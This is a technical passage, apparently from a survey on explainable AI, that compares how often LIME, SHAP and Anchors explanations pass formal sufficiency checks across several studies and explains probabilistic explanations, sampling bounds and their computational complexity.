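La Malfa and colleagues had expected high-precision explanations to do fairly well, because the boxes are small compared with the range of words the language model can suggest. One likely reason the explanations did badly is that a verifier can move all the left-out words in the worst direction at once. If each of 25 words can shift the score by one unit either way, random shifts typically add up to about 5 units because most cancel out, but in the worst case they add up to 25.

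These percentages are rough. If all 40 texts were counted, 12.5% is only five explanations, which would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 27% even if the texts had been chosen at random. La Malfa and colleagues didn't choose them at random, but included very strongly worded reviews and some that classifiers often get wrong, such as those with double negatives. We also can't tell from the table whether convolutional networks are harder to explain, because their words had more neighbors and therefore larger boxes.

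### Counting the exceptions to a rule

A rule is insufficient whether it has one exception in a million inputs or one in three, but most users would care about the difference. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured how common exceptions were to rules that Anchors produced for binarized neural networks. These networks have weights and activations that are all −1 or 1, and they can be written exactly as logical formulas.

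Their method combines this formula with two others, one for the rule and one for the permitted inputs. Each solution of the combined formula is a permitted input that satisfies the rule, together with its class. A program called a model counter then counts the solutions ("model" is the logicians' word for a solution). If $A$ is the rule, $P$ the set of permitted inputs and $c$ the predicted class, the measured precision is

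$$\frac{\#\{x \in P : x \text{ satisfies } A \text{ and } \kappa(x) = c\}}{\#\{x \in P : x \text{ satisfies } A\}}$$

For the rule "$x_1 = 1$" in the three-feature network, this gives the familiar 0.75.

Counting solutions exactly takes too long even for small networks, so Narodytska and colleagues used an approximate counter, ApproxMC3. It randomly divides the solutions into many groups of about the same size, counts the solutions in one group and multiplies by the number of groups. With the settings they chose, each count had at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. This guarantee is weak, but typical errors in earlier work were about 3.7%, and preliminary experiments gave similar errors for the ratio of two counts.

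Narodytska and colleagues took 300 random test inputs from each of three datasets and trained networks with about 25 neurons per layer. Anchors required a precision of at least 0.95 and reported an average above 0.99, but the precision found by counting was lower. They published the average gaps between the reported and counted precision, and subtracting these from 0.99 gives the approximate counted precision.

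| Dataset | Gap, all inputs | Measured precision | Gap, nearby inputs | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | about 0.86 | 0.08 | about 0.91 |
| Census income | 0.34 | about 0.65 | 0.20 | about 0.79 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | about 0.74 | 0.21 | about 0.78 |

A "nearby" input satisfies the rule and differs from the instance on at most half of the remaining features. In the three-feature network, this excludes (1,0,0), which differs on both remaining features, so the precision of "$x_1 = 1$" rises from 0.75 to 1.

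Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' estimates are unrealistically high for several datasets, which may be too harsh on the estimates. Their count weights every combination of feature values equally, while Anchors estimates precision under its own sampling distribution. Both figures can be correct, just as the rule "$x_1 = 1$" has a precision of 75% under one distribution and 96% under another. Still, a user who thought a precision of 0.99 meant that 99% of all possible inputs satisfying the rule get the same class would be badly misled about the census network, where roughly a third of the inputs that satisfied a typical rule got another class.

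### Boosted trees on five datasets

The widest range of results comes from 2019, when Ignatiev and colleagues checked LIME and Anchors on boosted trees. Their check allowed features outside the explanation to take any values. They explained every distinct input in five datasets and classed each explanation as insufficient, sufficient but redundant (some feature could be dropped), or minimal.

| Dataset | Inputs | LIME: insufficient | Redundant | Minimal | Anchors: insufficient | Redundant | Minimal |
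|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 5,579 | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| COMPAS | 778 | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Much of the difference between datasets comes from how many features a sufficient set needs. On the lending data, explanations from Anchors were already almost as long as minimal ones, so there was little to add. On the German credit data, Anchors explanations averaged about two features, but every sufficient set had at least three, so no two-feature explanation could be sufficient.

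In this experiment, LIME was given information that an ordinary user would not have. It takes the number of features to return as an input, and Ignatiev and colleagues set that number to the size of a minimal explanation their solver had already found. They report no clear winner between the two tools, but LIME might well have done worse with a fixed length.

LIME can return a redundant explanation even when it selects the same number of features as the solver. Suppose the solver has found {1,2} for the three-feature network, and LIME is set to return two features. If it returns {1,3}, the explanation is sufficient, but feature 1 is unnecessary because feature 3 alone is sufficient. On the German credit data, 14.7% of LIME's explanations were sufficient, and nearly all of these were redundant (14.6% of the total).

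Checking an explanation took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds on four of the datasets and 1.33 seconds on the German credit data. Anchors took 0.10 to 0.39 seconds to produce an explanation. For tree models of this size, users could check every explanation without waiting much longer.

The test allows every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Marques-Silva himself raises this objection to these results in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), and he points to later work with less negative findings.

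### Scores with and without background knowledge

In that later work, from 2022, Yu and colleagues checked the same explanations twice. They first allowed every combination of values, then only inputs that satisfy rules extracted from the data, such as "husbands are married".

The experiments used 24 public datasets and divided numerical features into four, five or six ranges, which gave 62 versions of the datasets. The classifiers were decision lists, boosted trees with 25 trees per class, and small binarized neural networks. For LIME and SHAP, the explanation consisted of every feature whose score supported the decision. The table shows the average share of correct explanations, first without the rules and then with them.

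| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1% → 31.1% | 38.3% → 60.6% | 8.2% → 47.9% |
| SHAP | 49.5% → 91.7% | 72.9% → 93.8% | 58.9% → 95.0% |
| Anchors | 24.0% → 73.9% | 13.9% → 73.0% | 6.6% → 70.1% |

SHAP is far ahead, probably in part because of how Yu and colleagues converted scores into sets. They took every feature with a supporting score, which can produce a very long explanation, and longer explanations pass more easily. In the three-feature network, all three SHAP values are positive, so this method returns the full set {1,2,3}, which passes but doesn't narrow down which features matter.

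The redundancy results fit this interpretation. Yu and colleagues give no overall percentage, but they found that the vast majority of correct explanations from all three tools were not minimal. Many were much larger than the minimal explanations they contained. This excess grew when they applied the rules, because the rules make smaller sets sufficient while the heuristic explanations stay the same size.

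Adding the rules raised every score, and Anchors' score on the binarized networks rose more than tenfold. The scores rose because the rules excluded many of the inputs that refuted the explanations, while the classifiers and explanations stayed the same. Yu and colleagues argue that the higher scores are more accurate, provided the rules are valid.

This argument is reasonable if the excluded inputs are impossible, but the rules sometimes fail on held-out data, so the higher scores may be somewhat inflated.

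Heuristic explainers were slower than the formal method on most of these models, although people usually defend them as faster. On the binarized networks, Anchors took an average of 11 seconds per explanation, LIME 16 and SHAP 183, while computing a minimal sufficient set took about 0.2 seconds. On decision lists, the formal method took about 2 milliseconds, while LIME and Anchors each took nearly 4 seconds and SHAP about 43. The exception was boosted trees, where SHAP took only 6 milliseconds and the formal method about 80. On the traffic-sign network in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the formal method took almost three hours and Anchors a fraction of a second.

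### Comparing the studies

Anchors is the only tool in all of the experiments that tested sufficiency, so its rates are the easiest to set side by side.

| Study | Classifiers | Permitted changes | Sufficient explanations from Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | Image networks | 0.01 or 0.001 per pixel | 3–25% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2022 | Decision lists, boosted trees, binarized networks | All combinations | 7–24% |
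| Yu and colleagues, 2022 | The same | Combinations that satisfy the rules | 70–74% |
| La Malfa and colleagues, 2021 | Text networks | Boxes around 15 or 25 neighbors | 0–12.5% |
| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2019 | Boosted trees | All combinations | 0.3–97% |

Averaging these scores into a single success rate for Anchors would be a mistake. In the continuous version of the three-feature network, the explanation {1} passes if the other features can move by at most 0.6 and fails if they can move by 0.8. Two researchers using these limits would report rates of 100% and 0% for the same explanation, and the average of 50% would describe neither test.

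Small differences in the limit matter on real networks too. In an MNIST experiment by Bassan and colleagues, the average verified explanation grew from 59 pixels at a limit of 0.007 to 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. Anchors chooses pixels without using this limit, so one of its explanations could easily pass at 0.007 and fail at 0.012. Papers that publish a rate therefore need to include the limit they used.

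The choice of dataset can affect the success rate more than the choice of explainer, even when the permitted changes are the same. Ignatiev and colleagues permitted all combinations and used the same kind of classifier on all five datasets, yet Anchors' success rate ranged from 0.3% to 97%. If they had tested only the lending data, Anchors would have looked excellent. Yu and colleagues averaged over 62 versions of their datasets, which makes a fluke less likely but hides the variation between datasets.

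The networks were also small by current standards. La Malfa and colleagues used networks with at most about 20,000 parameters. The CIFAR-10 network in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* had about 4 million weights in its largest layer, but many networks in use today have billions. Researchers chose networks that their verifiers could handle, and the rates may not hold for larger ones. More input features mean more ways to flip a decision, but a large network trained to resist attacks might have fewer nearby inputs that flip it.

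Attacks could provide some evidence about larger networks. The share of explanations that they refute is a minimum for the true failure rate.

Sample sizes also limit the precision of the rates for images. If the 100 MNIST images were a random sample, Anchors' score of 25% would be compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 35%. That range is narrow enough to show that most explanations from Anchors failed the check on this network, but too wide to show whether Anchors did better than SIS, which scored 22%.

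### What the explainers were built to do

Defenders of LIME and SHAP can fairly say that neither tool was offered as a way to find sufficient sets. Both only score features, and the researchers testing them turn the scores into sets. Marques-Silva likewise distinguishes feature attribution, which gives each feature a score, from feature selection, which returns a set. Even if LIME's five highest-scoring features are not sufficient, its scores may still describe the classifier's behavior near the instance quite well.

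The low rates still matter to anyone who reads a list of top features as the complete reason for a decision, whatever the tool's designers intended. The redundancy results also matter, because a user may assume that every listed feature was needed.

Anchors is harder to judge, because its rules are only supposed to hold with high probability. A rule with a few exceptions may be working as its designers intended. La Malfa and colleagues concede that Anchors was not designed to give the guarantee they tested for. On this view, measured precision is a fairer test than sufficiency, but only if it is measured on the same distribution Anchors used to estimate it.

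Marques-Silva replies that the designers' own definition justifies the stricter test. They describe an anchor as a rule that fixes the prediction locally, so that changes to the other feature values "do not matter". He argues that if this were literally true, the features in the rule would form a sufficient set. But the designers also define precision and a threshold below 100%, so their description is better read as informal than as a guarantee.

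Failures on inputs very different from the instance may also not count against an explanation that is only meant to hold locally. Many failures in the boosted-tree experiments were of this kind. This defense is weaker for the image results, where each pixel could change by at most 0.01. If those failures were real, most explanations from Anchors left out pixels that mattered even for tiny changes.

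## Sufficiency with rare exceptions

Rejecting an explanation because one input flips the decision can seem too strict. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 yes-or-no features. Feature 1 has a weight of 1,000 and every other feature has a weight of 1. The classifier returns class 1 if the total is at least 1,250. For the instance where every feature is 1, the smallest sufficient sets contain feature 1 and any 250 others. But if feature 1 stays at 1 and coin flips set the rest, the decision changes only if at least 750 of the other 999 features come up 0, which has a probability of less than one in $10^{50}$. Feature 1 alone therefore seems a better explanation than a list of 251 features, 250 of which are arbitrary.

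*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) describes a common complaint that sufficient sets are too rigid for practical use because they must hold in the worst case. Marques-Silva, who has developed much of the strict theory, concedes that formal explanations are often larger than people can take in.

### Precision

The relaxed standard allows exceptions as long as they are rare. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over the permitted inputs. The **precision** of a set of features $S$ is the probability that an input drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ gets class $c$, given that it agrees with the instance on $S$:

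$$\mathrm{prec}(S) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\kappa(x) = c \ \big|\ x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big]$$

An explanation is **δ-sufficient** if its precision is at least $\delta$, a threshold that the user chooses.

In the three-feature network with equally likely 0-or-1 values, {1} has a precision of 3/4, as before. If features 2 and 3 are instead drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the precision rises to 7/8, because with $x_1 = 1$ the score is $x_2 + x_3 - 0.5$, which is 0 or less only in a triangle with area 1/8. A user with a precision threshold of 80% would reject {1} in the first case and accept it in the second.

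A sufficient set has a precision of 1 under every distribution. With continuous features, though, a set can have a precision of 1 without being sufficient. An example is the linear classifier with the score $t(x) = 0.75x_1 + 0.75x_2 + x_3 - 1$. When $x_3 = 1$, the score is $0.75(x_1 + x_2)$, which is positive unless $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0. Random values from 0 to 1 have zero probability of both being 0, so {3} has a precision of exactly 1, but it is not sufficient because (0,0,1) flips the decision.

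A precision figure therefore means little without the input distribution used to compute it. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck argue in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) for using the distribution of the real data. The classifier was trained on such data, and users may not care how it classifies inputs that are very unlikely or impossible. But someone has to model this distribution, and any error in that model carries over to the precision.

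Wang and colleagues also point out that precision counts a narrow decision the same as a confident one, and that computing it exactly is hard even for simple models. They instead maximize the classifier's expected score, which gives a lower bound on precision. Let $E$ be the expected score with $S$ fixed, $U$ the highest possible score with $S$ fixed, and $T$ the score at which the decision changes. Precision is at least $(E - T)/(U - T)$. For {1} in the network with 0-or-1 values, $E = 0.5$, $U = 1.5$ and $T = 0$, so the bound is 1/3, while the true precision is 3/4.

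### What clean samples prove

A tester can estimate precision by drawing inputs that agree with the instance on $S$ and running the classifier on each. If a share $q$ of such inputs flips the decision, the chance of no flips in $n$ independent draws is $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 0.01$ and $n = 299$, this is about 4.95%. If 299 draws produce no flips, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 1%, meaning that a rate of 1% or more would produce this result less than 5% of the time.

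| Flip rate to rule out | Clean draws needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| one in a million | about 3 million |

These numbers don't depend on how many features the classifier has or how large it is, so the method works on networks that no verifier can handle.

If some draws do flip the decision, the tester has to estimate the precision rather than rule out a rate. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which $\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}$ draws are enough to put the estimate within $\epsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Estimating the precision to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 draws.

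The guarantee applies to one explanation chosen before the draws. If a tester checks 100 explanations that each have a flip rate of 1%, about five will probably show no flips in 299 draws, and reporting only those five would be misleading. An explainer that makes many checks while searching for an explanation has the same problem. Izza and colleagues correct for it by dividing the allowed chance of error among the features, since their procedure makes one estimate per feature. With 20 features, ruling out a 1% flip rate would then take 597 draws without a flip per check instead of 299.

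A random sample in which the decision never changes proves much less than a certificate does. In the handwriting experiment with a patch of 20 free pixels, only one coloring changes the decision, and 299 random colorings would almost certainly miss it. The tester would correctly conclude that the flip rate was below 1%, but the empty explanation would still be insufficient.

The conclusion also holds only for the distribution from which the inputs were drawn. For example, {1} can have a precision of 96% under one distribution and 75% under another. A certificate rules out flips under every distribution over the permitted inputs.

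### Why the hitting set test does not carry over

A strict test refutes an explanation as soon as it misses one changed set. With exceptions allowed, the tester has to know how many it misses. If all features are 0 or 1 and all inputs are equally likely, then

$$\mathrm{prec}(S) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contrastive examples that } S \text{ misses}}{2^{\,m-|S|}}$$

With 20 features free, it takes 10,486 missed examples to show that the precision is below 99%, so a small pool of stored examples is of little use.

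The minimal changed sets are no longer enough either, because they don't determine a feature set's precision. Suppose a second classifier differs from the three-feature network only in putting (0,0,0) in class 1. The contrastive explanations (CXps) for (1,1,1) are still {1,3} and {2,3}, so the sufficient sets are the same. But the precision of the empty set rises from 5/8 to 3/4, because one of the three exceptions is gone.

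A more basic problem is that adding a feature to an explanation can lower its precision. This can happen when explaining the instance (1,1) for a two-feature classifier that returns class 1 if $x_1 = 0$ or $x_2 = 1$.

| Explanation | Inputs left | Of these, in class 0 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| {1} | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {2} | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The only exception is (1,0), which changes feature 2. Fixing feature 1 removes (0,0) and (0,1), both in class 1, but keeps the exception. Fixing a yes-or-no feature halves the number of inputs, so if it removes fewer than half of the remaining exceptions, exceptions make up a larger share of the inputs that are left. This tends to happen with features that count against the decision, as $x_1 = 1$ does here.

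No collection of changed sets could make the hitting set test work for this classifier at a threshold of 70%. The empty set has to pass, and it hits every set in a collection only if the collection is empty. But then every feature set would pass, including {1}, which has a precision of only 50%.

Deletion also becomes unreliable. In an example from Arenas and colleagues, the instance is (1,1,1), and changing exactly one feature flips the decision, while changing two or three does not. With nothing fixed, the precision is 5/8. With one or two features fixed, it is 1/2, and with all three fixed it is 1. At a threshold of 5/8, deletion starts with all three features and cannot remove any of them, so it stops without reaching the empty set, which meets the threshold.

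### Explanations that allow exceptions are shorter

A program may have to check every subset of a δ-sufficient set to be sure the set is minimal. Izza and colleagues settle for **locally minimal** sets, from which no single feature can be removed, and find them by deletion. They cite an earlier experiment on decision trees in which 99.8% of such sets were minimal, so the three-feature example above may be unusual in practice.

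They compared these explanations with strict ones on random forests and on binarized neural networks that tell two handwritten digits apart. They gave all combinations of feature values equal weight.

| Data | Required precision | Strict explanation | Time | With exceptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 95% | 12.3 features | 0.36 s | 3.2 features | 5.40 s |
| Ionosphere | 95% | 21.5 | 0.06 s | 2.9 | 6.59 s |
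| Recidivism | 95% | 7.9 | 0.48 s | 5.8 | 1.75 s |
| Lending | 95% | 2.2 | 0.10 s | 1.7 | 0.15 s |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 99% | 28.8 pixels | 0.51 s | 10.1 pixels | 345 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 99% | 18.6 | 0.47 s | 12.0 | 28 s |

Allowing rare exceptions shortens explanations most where the strict explanations are long. A person can read three features of a credit application much more easily than twelve. On the lending data, there was little room to shorten the explanations.

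The shorter explanations took longer to compute because the program had to estimate how many exceptions there were instead of looking for one. For the digit images, it used an approximate counter, which is more accurate than sampling but slower. Of the 100 runs on the digits 0 and 8, 11 timed out.

### How hard it is to find a small explanation

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied the problem for logical circuits, which neural networks can imitate. Given an instance, a size limit $k$ and a threshold $\delta$ with $1/2 \le \delta < 1$, the problem is to decide whether any set of at most $k$ features has a precision of at least $\delta$. They proved this problem complete for the complexity class $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$. The NP part comes from choosing the set, and the PP part from checking it, which requires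 deciding whether the share of inputs that keep the class reaches $\delta$. Checking a set for strict sufficiency only requires deciding whether any exception exists.

Sampling makes checking manageable if the user can tolerate a small gap. Suppose the program must accept sets with a precision of at least $\delta$ and reject those below $\delta - \gamma$, but may give either answer in between. Wäldchen and colleagues show that $2\ln 3/\gamma^2$ draws, rounded up, then give the right answer with probability at least 2/3. For a gap of one percentage point ($\gamma = 0.01$), this is 21,973 draws.

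Finding a small set of features remains hard even with the gap. The set of all $d$ features is at most $d$ times as large as necessary, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any positive $\alpha$ unless P = NP. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result and that heuristics may still do well in practice.

Deletion quickly finds a minimal sufficient set for a decision tree, but Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal δ-sufficient set for every tree and threshold. They also identify easier cases, such as trees in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a positive decision into a negative one. The three-feature network has the same property, and all of the instance's features are 1, so adding a feature to the explanation never lowers the explanation's precision.

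For linear classifiers, computing the precision of even one feature set exactly is hard, but Subercaseaux and colleagues found an efficient approximate method. When all inputs are equally likely, the algorithm only needs to rank the features by how strongly they support the decision and add them in that order. It picks its threshold at random from a small range around $\delta$ to avoid the hard cases, where a set's precision almost equals the threshold, and then estimates precision by sampling. Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that a rejected loan applicant who asks for a 95% explanation won't mind getting one that holds for 94.9997% of similar applicants. A bank that has promised at least 95% can set $\delta$ slightly higher.

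### Averages over all instances are easier

The problem becomes easier if the explanation describes the classifier as a whole instead of one decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines the global precision of $S$ as its average precision over instances drawn from the distribution, and proves that adding a feature never lowers this average.

The two-feature classifier shows how the average can rise while the precision at (1,1) falls.

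| Instance | Class | Precision with nothing fixed | Precision with feature 1 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 5/8 | 3/4 |

Global precision is the chance that two random inputs with the same values on $S$ get the same class. Take a group of inputs that agree on $S$, and split it by a further yes-or-no feature. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the shares of the group in the two halves, and let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be the shares of each half in class 1. With two classes, the split raises the group's average precision by

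$$2P_0P_1(g_1 - g_0)^2$$

which cannot be negative because of the square. Here $P_0 = P_1 = 1/2$, $g_0 = 1$ and $g_1 = 1/2$, so the gain is 1/8, as in the table.

Deletion therefore works again, and Bassan and colleagues show that it finds a minimal global explanation in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. It also does so for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, if the distribution is a fixed dataset, because the program can compute the average by going through the rows. Finding a minimal δ-sufficient set for a single decision of a neural network or tree ensemble remains hard even on a fixed dataset, unless P = NP.

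These results don't help someone who has to explain one decision. In the table, adding feature 1 improves the global explanation but makes the explanation of (1,1) worse.

A fixed dataset can also make the problem look easier than it is. As with stored samples, a feature that differs in every row, such as an exact income, passes the sufficiency test for any classifier, here with a global precision of 1. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object more broadly that a dataset with many features covers a negligible part of the input space, so an explanation fitted to it may miss interactions that appear elsewhere.

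Their own method queries the classifier on new inputs and looks for the combinations of features that most affect its output. With high probability, it returns a set whose global precision is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible for its size. Its running time grows with $(ck/\epsilon)^k$, where $k$ is the size limit and $c$ is the largest number of values a feature can take. With yes-or-no features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this factor is 1,600 for two features and ten billion for five. The method also assumes that the features are independent, which is rarely true of real data.

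### When each standard fits

Precision is the wrong measure if someone is looking for the exceptions. In the classifier with 1,000 features, a person who can choose the other 999 values can produce an exception by setting 750 of them to 0, even though coin flips would almost never do so.

A strict test is also better when exceptions are rare but would do serious harm. A precision of 99.9% over 100,000 decisions a year allows about 100 exceptions. If even one exception in a million is too many, the tester needs about three million draws without an exception. For a small model, a verifier may need less computation.

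Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, argue that people who make high-risk decisions must be certain that an explanation is sound. They add that an explanation consistent with both an approved and a declined loan gives no insight into why the bank declined one of them. The first point is convincing, but the second is too strong. In the classifier with 1,000 features, feature 1 is consistent with both classes, yet class 1 is impossible without it and almost certain with it when coin flips set the other features. The paper also develops probabilistic explanations, because strict ones are often too long.

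A probabilistic standard better describes what a classifier usually does, as long as the tester can defend the distribution. Assuming that feature values are independent and equally likely simplifies proofs but is hard to defend for most real data. Suppose the 1,000 features come from sensors, and in 1% of the cases where feature 1 is 1, a power failure sets all the others to 0. The precision of {1} is then at most 99%, and a calculation based on that assumption would miss nearly all of the exceptions. The tester also has to measure precision again when the population changes, because it can change even if the classifier stays the same.
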